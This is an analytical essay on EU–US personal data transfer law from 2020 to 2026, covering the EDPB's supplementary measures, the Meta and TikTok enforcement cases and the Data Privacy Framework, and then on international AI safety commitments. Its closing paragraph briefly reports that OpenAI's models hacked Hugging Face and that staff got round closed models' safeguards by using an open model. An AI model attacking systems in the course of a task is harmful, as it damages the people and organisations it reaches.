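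European intelligence agencies also answer to national courts and to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In October 2020, in Privacy International's case against the British government, the CJEU ruled that EU law applies when a member state orders telecoms companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies, and that it forbids indiscriminate transfers. The ruling subjected European surveillance that works through companies to a test similar to the one the court had applied to Section 702.

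American officials are partly right to object that the EU is inconsistent. EU data protection law generally does not apply when a member state's agency taps a cable itself, without ordering a company to help, yet the EU's Court of Justice counted the same practice under Executive Order 12333 against the United States. The EU could remove the inconsistency by holding its own members to the stricter standard, but that would not make American law any more adequate.

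## Contracts after 2020 and the technical measures that support them

The judgment that ended Privacy Shield left the standard contractual clauses in force. Murphy describes them as reportedly the most popular tool for sending personal data out of the EU.

### Why the clauses survived

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the clauses were not invalid merely because they could not bind foreign authorities (paragraph 136), since the GDPR did not require such general terms to contain every safeguard (paragraphs 128–130). Where those authorities could interfere with the data, the exporter might have to add supplementary measures, meaning technical, contractual or organisational protections beyond the clauses (paragraphs 126 and 133).

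Data sent under a contract must have protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, the same standard as for an adequacy decision (paragraphs 96 and 105). The clauses were valid only if they contained effective ways to secure that protection in practice and to stop a transfer when the parties broke the clauses or could not honour them (paragraph 137).

The judges pointed to several safeguards. Companies must check the destination's law, and if they cannot comply, they must report this and stop the transfers (paragraphs 140–142). The regulator must step in if they do not (paragraph 121). If the destination's law prevents compliance, the recipient must return or destroy the data it already holds (paragraph 143). An exporter that continues the transfers despite a warning about a change in the law must pass the warning to its regulator, which can audit the recipient (paragraph 145).

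The clauses survived because they require companies to stop relying on them when they don't protect the data. This rule is sensible but depends on someone noticing the failure and being willing to act on it. The clauses were also of limited use to many companies sending data to the United States, because the same judgment had found surveillance under Section 702 excessive. A European firm sending readable data to an American company subject to that law could hardly conclude that the clauses protected it.

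The ruling also moved the job of assessing foreign surveillance from the Commission to individual companies. The Commission had misjudged US surveillance even after long talks with American officials, and now a travel company in Dublin had to make its own assessment. The court had some justification, since the exporter chooses to send the data and, unlike the Commission, knows exactly what it is sending. But that knowledge is little help in working out what a foreign intelligence service can do with the data.

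### What an exporter must assess

The court did not specify which supplementary measures would be good enough (EDPB, 2021). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national regulators sit, published draft guidance in November 2020 and adopted the final version in June 2021. That guidance, *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools to ensure compliance*, sets out six steps.

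The Dublin firm would first list its transfers, including any by the California host to its subcontractors. Letting someone abroad view data on a European server also counts as a transfer. The firm would then confirm which legal tool it was using and check whether law or practice in the destination undermined that tool. If so, it would choose supplementary measures and complete any formalities they required. It would repeat the exercise from time to time.

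In the third step, which is the hardest, the firm has to consider what kind of data it is sending, in what form, to whom and why, and then which authorities could demand it from the recipient.

Companies and regulators disagreed about whether the likelihood of surveillance should count when assessing a transfer. Most companies will never receive a demand from an intelligence agency, and it seems excessive to block a payroll transfer because of a law that nobody applies to payrolls. Under the draft guidance, exporters were not to rely on subjective factors such as the likelihood of access. The final version gave more weight to the companies' argument. According to DataGuidance's *EDPB adopts final version of recommendations on supplementary measures* (2021), the final version emphasised the practices of foreign authorities and let exporters consider the recipient's own experience. An exporter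 may go ahead despite a troubling law if it can show that it has no reason to believe the authorities will apply that law to its data.

Secrecy makes it hard to show that a recipient has had no government demands for data, because an American company that has never received a directive may give the same answer as one forbidden to disclose one. The European Data Protection Board therefore wants other evidence to support the recipient's account and does not treat a lack of past demands as decisive. The exporter must also consider laws that let an agency take data without the recipient's involvement, for instance by tapping a cable.

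### The EDPB's use cases

The recommendations work through seven use cases. The EDPB identifies a measure that can protect the data in each of the first five, but could not think of one for the last two. According to the annex containing the use cases, the technical measures should prevent authorities from identifying people or inferring information about them, even where local law entitles the authorities to the data.

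**Encrypted storage.** If the Dublin firm uses its California host only for backups, it can encrypt the files before sending them and keep the key in Ireland. The encryption must withstand the foreign government's attempts to break it for as long as the data needs to stay secret, and the software must implement it correctly. Only the exporter, or someone it trusts in the EU or in a country with equivalent protection, may control the key.

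A firm that wants an American company to analyse its bookings can pseudonymise the data by replacing customers' names with codes and keeping the list that links them in Europe. This may not be enough, because an agency with airline passenger lists could match an unusual itinerary to one person. The firm therefore has to satisfy itself that the authorities could not identify anyone by combining the coded bookings with information they may already hold.

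Encrypting data in transit protects it from an agency tapping the cables, which was one of the court's concerns about Executive Order 12333. But it doesn't protect the data from an order requiring the recipient to disclose it, because the recipient decrypts the data on arrival.

Some countries' laws exempt certain recipients, such as those providing medical treatment or legal services, from surveillance demands. If the exemption covers both the data and the protected recipient's means of decrypting it, encrypted transmission to that recipient can be enough. This protection depends partly on a law that binds the authorities.

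In **split processing**, the exporter divides the data between processors in different countries so that none can reconstruct it alone. The processors can still do some calculations. To add up its payroll, the Dublin firm could split a salary of €50,000 into two numbers that add up to it, such as a randomly chosen 731,000 and −681,000, and send one to each processor. Each processor adds up the numbers it receives for all employees, and the firm adds the two totals to get the payroll. If the random numbers are drawn from a large enough range, neither processor learns anyone's salary. The protection fails if the two countries' authorities pool what they obtain, so the United States and Britain, which share signals intelligence, would be a poor choice.

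Many cloud services have to process data in readable form. A customer-service system, for example, has to search names and messages. The provider may encrypt the data on its disks and on the network, but it also holds the keys, so an agency can order it to hand over readable text. Where the foreign law allows excessive access and applies in practice to the data, the EDPB could not envisage any effective technical measure using current technology.

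**Remote access and shared business data.** A company may let staff at a foreign branch or parent company read European data, for example to run a shared personnel system. The EDPB reached the same conclusion about this arrangement, because someone who can read a record on a screen can be made to copy it.

The last two examples cover a lot of ordinary business. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) warned that the draft might rule out transfers to any recipient that needed unencrypted data or the keys, and might push organisations to keep more data in Europe. Immuta's *The Technical Fix for International Data Transfers* (2023), an article from a data security company, argued that even pseudonymisation and split processing do not easily allow the recipient to analyse the data. It also argued that the draft's test for pseudonymised data was closer to the test for anonymous data, which nobody can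 trace back to a person.

The difficulty is real, although Immuta sells data protection software and so had an interest in how companies read the guidance. More detailed data is more useful to an analyst, but it also makes people easier to recognise. The payroll sum works because it needs only a total, whereas a recipient that has to find and answer one customer's complaint must be able to read it.

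### Removing the ability to comply

Suppose the California host now stores only encrypted backups, and the key is in Dublin. If a US agency serves the host with a directive, the host has no need to resist. It can hand over every file it has, and the agency won't be able to read them. The contract still doesn't bind the agency, but that no longer matters much because the host doesn't have the key. Proposals for checks built into AI chips draw on a similar idea.

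Encryption also reduces the problem of detection. Under the contract alone, the Dublin firm needed to know whether the agency had made a demand, which the host might be forbidden to disclose. With encryption, the firm needs to know whether its key is safe and whether it encrypted the files correctly. Both the firm and a European regulator can check these things.

Encryption does not remove all need for trust. The agency could still try to steal the key, and the firm has to trust the software that generated it. If the firm keeps the key with the European subsidiary of an American company, the parent may be able to obtain it, and a US court may be able to order the parent to do so. The host can also see when files arrive and how large they are. A supplier that controls the encryption software could alter it, willingly or under orders, so that the next backup leaves Ireland in readable form.

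The measure works best when the recipient can do its job without the withheld ability, as when a backup host stores files it doesn't need to read. Facebook's parent company needed to read its users' data, so technical measures helped little in the largest case.

### Meta: €1.2 billion

On 22 May 2023, nearly ten years after Schrems first complained, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transferring European users' data to the United States. Meta had been using the European Commission's 2021 clauses together with supplementary measures, but the DPC found that these did not address the risks the court had identified in 2020. Policies for reviewing government demands, for example, could not change what US law compelled Meta to do.

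The DPC gave Meta five months to suspend further transfers and six months to stop unlawfully processing, including storing, the data it had already sent to the United States. The DPC had proposed only the suspension. Other European regulators objected, and the EDPB, which settles disputes between regulators, required a fine and an order covering past transfers.

The suspension never took effect. In July 2023, before the deadline, the European Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework, which gave Meta a different legal basis for the same transfers. Meta also challenged the DPC's decision in court, and Irish data protection fines become payable only once a court has confirmed them. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported in September that the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and that companies had paid barely €20 million, so Meta had paid at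 most about €20 million of its €1.2 billion fine.

### TikTok: €530 million

TikTok kept European users' data on servers in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could view it remotely. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes the case against TikTok as the first enforcement action over transfers to China, and the first over remote access rather than storage.

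On 2 May 2025, after an inquiry that began in September 2021, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced that it had fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not telling users about them in its privacy policy. If the company did not comply within six months, it would have to suspend the transfers.

TikTok relied on the standard clauses and supplementary measures. In its written assessment of Chinese law, it identified material differences between EU standards and China's counter-espionage, anti-terrorism and other laws, but it maintained that those laws did not apply to remote access. The DPC concluded that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data had equivalent protection. Because TikTok had not assessed the problem properly, it had no sound basis for choosing measures to solve it.

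TikTok appealed, which automatically suspended payment of the fines, according to Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated*. In November 2025, the High Court judge Rory Mulcahy also suspended the transfer ban in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (2025). RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that he considered the risk to users limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok would be almost impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court kept the ban suspended in April 2026.

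Mulcahy decided the main appeal, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2026), on 3 June 2026. TikTok had argued that an exporter only needs to satisfy itself that the data is protected. Mulcahy rejected this as unworkable, as Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains. He reasoned that if the law requires an assessment, it must require an adequate one, and that a regulator may examine whether the assessment "demonstrates what it purports to demonstrate". He upheld both findings of infringement.

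But he also found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and had failed to explain why Project Clover, a TikTok programme of pseudonymisation and other privacy measures, made no difference to the orders it should impose. He cancelled the corrective orders and sent the question of which orders to impose back to the DPC. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 30 June that TikTok could keep moving European data to China in the meantime.

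The fine's status is less clear. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the June ruling upheld the DPC's power to fine TikTok but left the amount for a further judgment. Mulcahy delivered a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June. Stanciuc reported that day that the €530 million fine still stood, but she attributed this to the earlier ruling, so her article is weak evidence of what the later judgment decided.

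### How much of this is verification?

A regulator can demand a transfer assessment, read it and reject it, whereas the Commerce Department asked less of companies under Safe Harbor. The TikTok ruling makes rejection easier. Arthur Cox notes that the regulator only has to find a gap in the exporter's reasoning and does not have to study the foreign country's law independently. That is fair, because the exporter wants to send the data and should have to justify it.

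When regulators review a data transfer assessment, they are still mostly checking a document. Ireland's Data Protection Commission faulted TikTok for failing to address potential access by Chinese authorities. It did not need to establish whether any Chinese agency had ever looked at a European's account, and it would have had great difficulty finding out. A regulator could therefore accept a carefully argued assessment that is wrong about what happens in practice.

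The inquiry also showed how much a regulator may depend on the company for basic facts. TikTok told the DPC throughout that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In February 2025, TikTok discovered that it had stored a limited amount there. The DPC sent its draft decision to other European regulators that month and learned of the stored data only when TikTok reported it in April, more than three years into the inquiry. TikTok says it has since deleted the data.

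Meta and TikTok are also unusual exporters, because regulators investigated each of them for years and both could afford specialist advice on foreign law. Their cases do not show how often smaller companies get the assessment wrong. But TikTok submitted several expert opinions on Chinese law and still failed to produce an adequate assessment, and a small firm filling in a template is unlikely to understand Chinese intelligence law better.

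A regulator can check an exporter's safeguards more easily when they rely on encryption, because the checks don't require access to a foreign intelligence agency. The regulator can visit the Dublin firm, inspect a backup before the firm sends it, see who controls the key and test whether the California host could recover the text without that key.

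## The Data Privacy Framework, 2022 to 2026

The CJEU annulled Privacy Shield because American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no independent tribunal to hear their complaints about it. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) addressed both problems. In July 2023 the European Commission relied on that order to adopt its third adequacy decision for American companies, the Data Privacy Framework. Companies still certify themselves to the Commerce Department and answer to the FTC. More than 3,700 were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

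### Necessity and proportionality as American rules

Under the order, an agency may intercept communications only after determining that doing so is necessary to advance a "validated intelligence priority". The interception must also be proportionate to that priority, taking into account the privacy of everyone affected, whatever their nationality. "Necessary" and "proportionate" are terms from EU law, and no earlier American rule had applied them to foreigners in this form. The agency must first consider less intrusive sources, such as diplomatic reporting, but interception doesn't have to be the only way to get the information.

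The Director of National Intelligence draws up the priorities. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, an official in the Director's own office, assesses whether each one serves a legitimate objective and avoids the prohibited ones, such as suppressing dissent. If the Director disagrees with the officer, the president sees both views.

The list of twelve legitimate objectives matters a great deal because a necessity test is only as strict as the objective it is applied to. Some of the objectives are narrow, such as protecting against hostage-taking, but others are very broad, such as understanding the intentions of foreign governments and assessing threats like climate change and public health risks. An agency could plausibly find it necessary to read a great deal of European correspondence on those subjects.

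The order is stricter about bulk collection than Obama's Directive 28 was. To collect in bulk, an agency must determine that it cannot reasonably get the information through targeted collection, and it must try to limit what it gathers. The limits on how agencies use bulk data now also cover data they hold temporarily while looking for a target, except in a short initial technical phase.

Two provisions let the government change these limits in secret. The president can add objectives and can keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security. Departments with intelligence agencies can also issue classified guidance on which of their activities the order covers, and the bodies that hear complaints must treat that guidance as binding.

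### A complaint from Dublin

Suppose the Irish customer from the earlier example suspects that a US agency has read the emails her travel company stores in California. She sends a written complaint to Ireland's data protection authority. She has to say why she suspects a violation, how she thinks her data reached the United States and what she wants done about it. She does not have to show that an agency collected her data, the requirement that made it so hard for foreigners to sue in ordinary American courts. The authority checks her identity and the form of the complaint, then sends it to Washington.

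The Civil Liberties Protection Officer has access to the agencies' information and investigates whether an agency broke an American rule, such as the Constitution, the surveillance statute or the order. If the rules allowed the collection, the complaint fails, even if an EU court would have thought it excessive. The officer must apply the law impartially but also give "appropriate deference" to national security officials.

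If the officer finds that the NSA kept the customer's emails longer than its procedures permit, the officer can order the agency to delete them, and the agency must obey. In other cases the remedy might be to stop the collection or recall an intelligence report. The Irish authority then passes on the same standard reply the customer would receive if the NSA had never collected her data, which states that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or led the officer to require "appropriate remediation".

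Either she or the intelligence agency can ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the case. The court is part of the Justice Department, not the judiciary. The Attorney General appoints its judges from outside the government and may remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. Three judges hear the case and choose a special advocate with a security clearance to argue for her interests. Secrecy rules restrict what the advocate can tell her. The judges can overrule the officer and order remedies that the agencies must carry out.

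The court replies with the same sentence, using its own name in place of the officer's. The Commerce Department keeps a record of her complaint and must ask the agencies at least every five years whether they have declassified any information about it.

This is a real improvement on Privacy Shield's Ombudsperson. The reply is uninformative for a good reason, since an honest one would let any foreign spy find out whether the Americans were watching. But neither the customer nor the Irish authority that forwarded her complaint can tell whether it achieved anything. They depend on someone inside the US government to tell them whether the process works.

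The order gives part of that job to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a bipartisan watchdog in the executive branch. The board is "encouraged" to review the complaint system every year, check that the officer and the judges have full access to information, and publish an unclassified report. The Attorney General must also consult the board before appointing judges.

### Latombe v Commission

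Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new adequacy decision. He sits on the board of the French data protection authority but sued as a private individual. The General Court, whose rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice, rejected all his claims on 3 September 2025.

*The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, by the legal scholar Nash (2025), gives the fullest available account. Latombe argued that the Review Court was dependent on the executive, partly because the Attorney General had to consult the PCLOB about the court's judges and the PCLOB was itself part of the executive. The General Court answered that the PCLOB had to be bipartisan and that its members could not be serving in the government. It also examined the qualifications required of the Review Court's judges, the extent to which the executive could supervise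 them and the effect of their decisions. It concluded that the Review Court was independent and impartial.

Latombe's second argument was that the agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court replied that the surveillance statute authorised only targeted collection, and that the 2020 judgment had not required prior approval, so later review by the Data Protection Review Court was enough. That is a fair reading of the judgment, which criticised the lack of any judicial review of bulk collection without saying when the review had to happen. But the Review Court acts only on complaints, and few people will complain about surveillance they don't know about.

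He also objected that US law has no general ban on important decisions made entirely by computer. The General Court found that the GDPR would still apply in many such cases, and that US laws on credit, housing and employment covered most of the rest.

The court assessed the United States as of July 2023, when the Commission adopted the decision. Nash explains that Latombe had brought an action for annulment, in which judges review whether a decision was lawful when it was made, so they could not consider how the order had worked since. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, objects that the Court of Justice has judged adequacy decisions on the facts at the time of the case. Both earlier judgments arose from questions that an Irish court had referred, and this difference in procedure may explain why the General Court used the earlier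 date. The ruling is evidence that the Commission's decision was defensible in 2023, but not that the safeguards were still in place by the time of the judgment.

Latombe appealed, and his appeal was still pending in November 2026. The Court of Justice could dismiss it without reaching these questions, because the General Court never decided whether he was entitled to sue. If it does reach them, it may be less accommodating than the General Court, which did not apply the Court of Justice's stricter rulings on intelligence services. Nash thinks it is unclear whether the Court of Justice would do the same.

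### The oversight board and the FTC

In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the PCLOB, who contested the dismissals in court. In November 2025, Nash reported that the board still lacked a quorum and probably could not open new investigations. PCLOB's *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards* (2025), a staff report on the agencies' new policies under the order, had still appeared that September, with a statement from one board member, Beth Williams. Such a review covers the agencies' written policies, and it carries less weight without a bipartisan board behind it.

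The General Court relied on the board's bipartisan membership to reject Latombe's first argument. By the day of the judgment, the board had been without its Democratic members for more than seven months, but the court could not consider this because it was assessing the situation as it stood in 2023.

The second change concerned the FTC, which polices the companies. Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without giving any of these reasons. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal and overruled a 1935 precedent. It held that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will.

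EU law requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and under the GDPR the Commission must check for one when it assesses a foreign country. The Commission's 2023 decision had cited the protection against dismissal that the US Supreme Court later struck down. On 31 July Talus, the chair of the European Data Protection Board, wrote to the European commissioner responsible and asked the Commission to "closely assess" whether the judgment affected the framework, but did not ask for its suspension (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*).

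### What continued after Section 702 lapsed

Congress had let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, a little over two weeks before the Slaughter judgment. The debate over renewing it mostly concerned Americans. Some Republicans wanted the government to get a warrant before searching collected data for US citizens' messages. Many Democrats withdrew their support after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. Trump then made his approval conditional on an unrelated election bill, as Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes.

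Collection continued under the surveillance court's one-year approval, which the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) dates to 17 March 2026. Roll Call noted in July that nobody had tested this in court since the lapse, but some members of Congress expected a challenge. A challenger would have to overcome both the 2008 precedent, a case that Yahoo lost, and the provision for such gaps, which Congress has since made clearer.

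Senior members of the intelligence committees want to renew the law before Democratic majorities take over in the new Congress. On 18 November, Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the Republican senator Mike Rounds planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wants the law renewed this year because he expects the next Congress to insist on a very different one. On 20 November, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups would oppose any renewal without major reforms. Congress had not renewed the law by then.

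The lapse could leave Europeans better protected. Once the approval runs out, unless Congress acts, the government will generally have to meet the older test of probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and the customer in Dublin is neither. But the agencies could still collect data abroad under Executive Order 12333, and the president may try to fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service describes a letter of 6 June in which two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to look for other ways of watching the same targets and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorising it. Such an order could replace limits set by Congress with limits set by the president.

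### Has the framework lost its basis?

Schrems and his campaign group noyb argue that it has. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counted 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC, and concluded that the framework's "entire structure" had "just collapsed". Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way. The group also argues that the Review Court is independent only because of an order that Trump can change at any time. Schrems announced a new lawsuit in July (Rath, *Datentransfers in die USA*, 2026) but had not filed it by mid-November.

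The officials who run the framework disagreed at a privacy conference in November, Duball reported. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Commerce Department, saw no "practical impact", because the FTC still had the power and the duty to enforce companies' promises. He added that complaints go through the company, an independent complaints body and arbitration before they reach the FTC. Louisa Klingvall, a European Commission official, said the ruling was "chiefly related to the commercial side" and did not affect other legal routes for data. She said the matter was under "ongoing assessment".

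Klingvall is right about which side the ruling affects, since the FTC never had authority over intelligence agencies. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) give the most detailed defence of the Review Court in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They argue that the Supreme Court stopped Congress from limiting the president's power to dismiss senior officials, whereas the executive limited itself when it set up the Review Court. The Supreme Court also declined to decide whether its reasoning applied to judges of specialised courts, and left intact older rulings that allow job protection for lower-ranking officers. The three scholars advocated this design in 2022, so they are defending their own idea, but their reading of the ruling is careful and noyb does not answer it in its article.

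The officials' argument is weaker on the commercial side. Companies' conduct is half of what an adequacy decision covers, so the EU's requirement for an independent regulator applies there too. Greenstein's reply is about what the FTC does, but in 2020 the Court of Justice faulted the Ombudsperson because nothing in the Commission's decision protected the post from dismissal. It didn't ask whether anyone had been dismissed or put under pressure. A court using the same approach would ask whether the president can remove commissioners who displease him, and he now can. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2026), a German-based forum for constitutional scholars, argues that this rules out any oversight comparable to the European standard.

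So noyb has a strong case that the adequacy decision is now vulnerable, but "collapsed" overstates it, because the decision remains in force and companies can still lawfully rely on it. If it fell only because of the FTC, many transfers could move to standard contractual clauses, which European regulators supervise.

### What a president can withdraw

Executive Order 14086's limits on surveillance and its complaint system also apply to data sent under the standard contractual clauses, so a European exporter can cite these protections when it assesses American law. If a president revoked the order, the adequacy decision and the clauses would lose the same support at once.

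A president could revoke the executive order with a signature. Nash notes that Trump revoked more than 80 executive orders on the first day of his second term. Trump left this one in place, probably because revoking it would put American companies' access to European data at risk. This kind of self-interest can be quite a good safeguard, but it lasts only as long as a president values the data flows more than what he would gain by ending the order's limits.

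Christakis and colleagues point out that the executive must obey its own regulations while they remain in force, and that the Attorney General would need a public, reasoned procedure to repeal the regulation that established the Review Court. This would slow an attempt to abolish the court, but it would not stop the president from revoking the order's limits on surveillance. After consulting other officials, the Attorney General can also immediately end the EU's access to the complaint system on the ground that this access no longer serves the national interest.

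If the United States did any of this openly, the Commission could suspend or repeal its decision, which depends on the regulation staying in place. A secret change is more dangerous because nothing would prompt the Commission to respond. The president could add an unpublished objective, or a department could issue classified guidance that took a programme outside the order, and the published text would stay the same.

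The events of 2026 count against relying on legislation alone, although an act of Congress would be harder for one person to undo. The Supreme Court removed the statutory protection Congress had given the FTC's independence, while the Review Court's self-imposed rules survived. Christakis and colleagues think a statute creating the Review Court would almost certainly have led to litigation over the same issue. Section 702 expired, along with the limits it placed on the agencies, because Congress failed to agree on an extension.

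None of the changes since January 2025 broke the promises in Executive Order 14086. The president dismissed members of a board that the order only encouraged to check on the agencies, the Supreme Court changed the status of a regulator, and Congress let a law expire. Europe could see these changes but could not prevent them. It can respond by withdrawing the adequacy decision, but that would be expensive now that thousands of companies rely on it. The Commission left Safe Harbor in force in 2013 for the same reason.

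## What states and companies have promised on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, the month the Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House. These included testing their systems before release, reporting publicly on what their models could do, and guarding unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any on the market in 2023.

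### Bletchley, November 2023

Governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

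In the declaration, the governments "resolve" to cooperate and to support a network of scientific research, and they "encourage" developers to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities. "As appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times. No government undertook to test a model, limit one or let anyone else inspect one. The declaration's main value was that the United States and China both signed the same description of the problem.

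On the second day, a smaller group went a little further. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and the leading Western developers recognised the importance of governments and companies working together on testing. China was not in the group, so the statement did not help the United States and China, the two governments with the least reason to trust each other.

### The Seoul company commitments, May 2024

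The most specific promises came from companies. On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, sixteen of them signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, China's Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more signatories by February 2025.

Each company promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be "intolerable", check how close its models were to them, and explain how it would keep the risk below them. It would continue developing a model only if it judged that the remaining risk was below the threshold. If no measures could keep the risk that low, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all. The UK government put this last promise near the top of its press release.

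This is a real promise to stop, but the company that makes it also decides when it applies. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, which puts it over the threshold the developer has chosen. The developer can add a filter, judge that the filter brings the risk back below the threshold, and release the model without any outsider's agreement. Under the commitments, thresholds should take account of input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". Companies should also explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess the risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this requirement by saying so.

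The developer could also change its policy, since the signatories' approaches "may evolve", but signatories promise to announce any change and give their reasons. They can keep details from the public if publishing them would increase the risk or reveal too much commercial information, though they should still share more with trusted actors such as their home governments.

The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The deadline makes this promise easier to check. Anthropic welcomed the commitments of "over 16" companies to follow such plans. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind in 2025, so most of the signatories kept the promise, but several did not.

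Governments could have set the thresholds themselves instead of leaving them to the companies. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian Government, is a general statement of principles from ten countries and the EU. China was again absent. Ministers from 27 nations then agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. The statement from the French summit contained no such thresholds.

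### Nuclear weapons, Paris and New Delhi

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment is short and clear, and both governments could keep it because it concerns their own forces. But neither offered the other a way to inspect its command system, and it would be hard to design one that a nuclear power would accept.

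The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted the emphasis from safety to access, investment and jobs. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against heavy regulation in his speech.

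At the New Delhi summit a year later, more than eighty countries backed a declaration, this time including both the United States and China. Its projects for sharing the benefits of AI were voluntary. Leading developers also made new promises to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test them better in more languages. These promises are useful but have little to do with dangerous capabilities. In a little over two years, the summits had attracted more signatories, but what governments signed had less and less safety content.

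### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU and Israel were among the first to sign, but China did not sign. Signing alone does not bind a state to the treaty's terms. The treaty takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

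States that ratify must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, set up some form of independent domestic oversight, and report to a conference of the parties on what they have done.

The treaty lets states exclude much of what they would least like others to examine. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions, but the treaty's own mechanisms do not cover them. National defence is entirely outside its scope. Research on systems not yet made available is also mostly exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. For private companies, each state may either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate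 measures".

A country could therefore comply with every article of the convention and still allow a military AI project, or the training of a very powerful commercial model up to the point of release. The convention sets no limit on how capable a model may be. It was written mainly for cases such as a biased benefits system or an opaque court decision, where it may be useful.

### The Security Council, September 2026

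On 23 September 2026, the heads of three AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI* that France had convened the meeting, the Council's first devoted specifically to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and international cooperation would be necessary, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He also asked for fast, shared incident reporting, and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

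Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments begin with narrow agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system. Amodei also wanted countries to work out how to verify what models can do, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

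Verifying what a model can do is different from verifying that a commitment has been kept. A government could thoroughly test a model that a rival handed over and learn how dangerous it was, without learning whether the rival had withheld another. Most of the work since Bletchley has gone into testing models. Amodei's call for governments to check each other went beyond anything in the summit texts.

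The companies have an interest in the answer because, as Roytburg points out, a few rich companies can most easily satisfy a regime of extensive testing and verification. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for openly shared models, told the Council that concentration of power was a bigger risk than powerful AI. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. His staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

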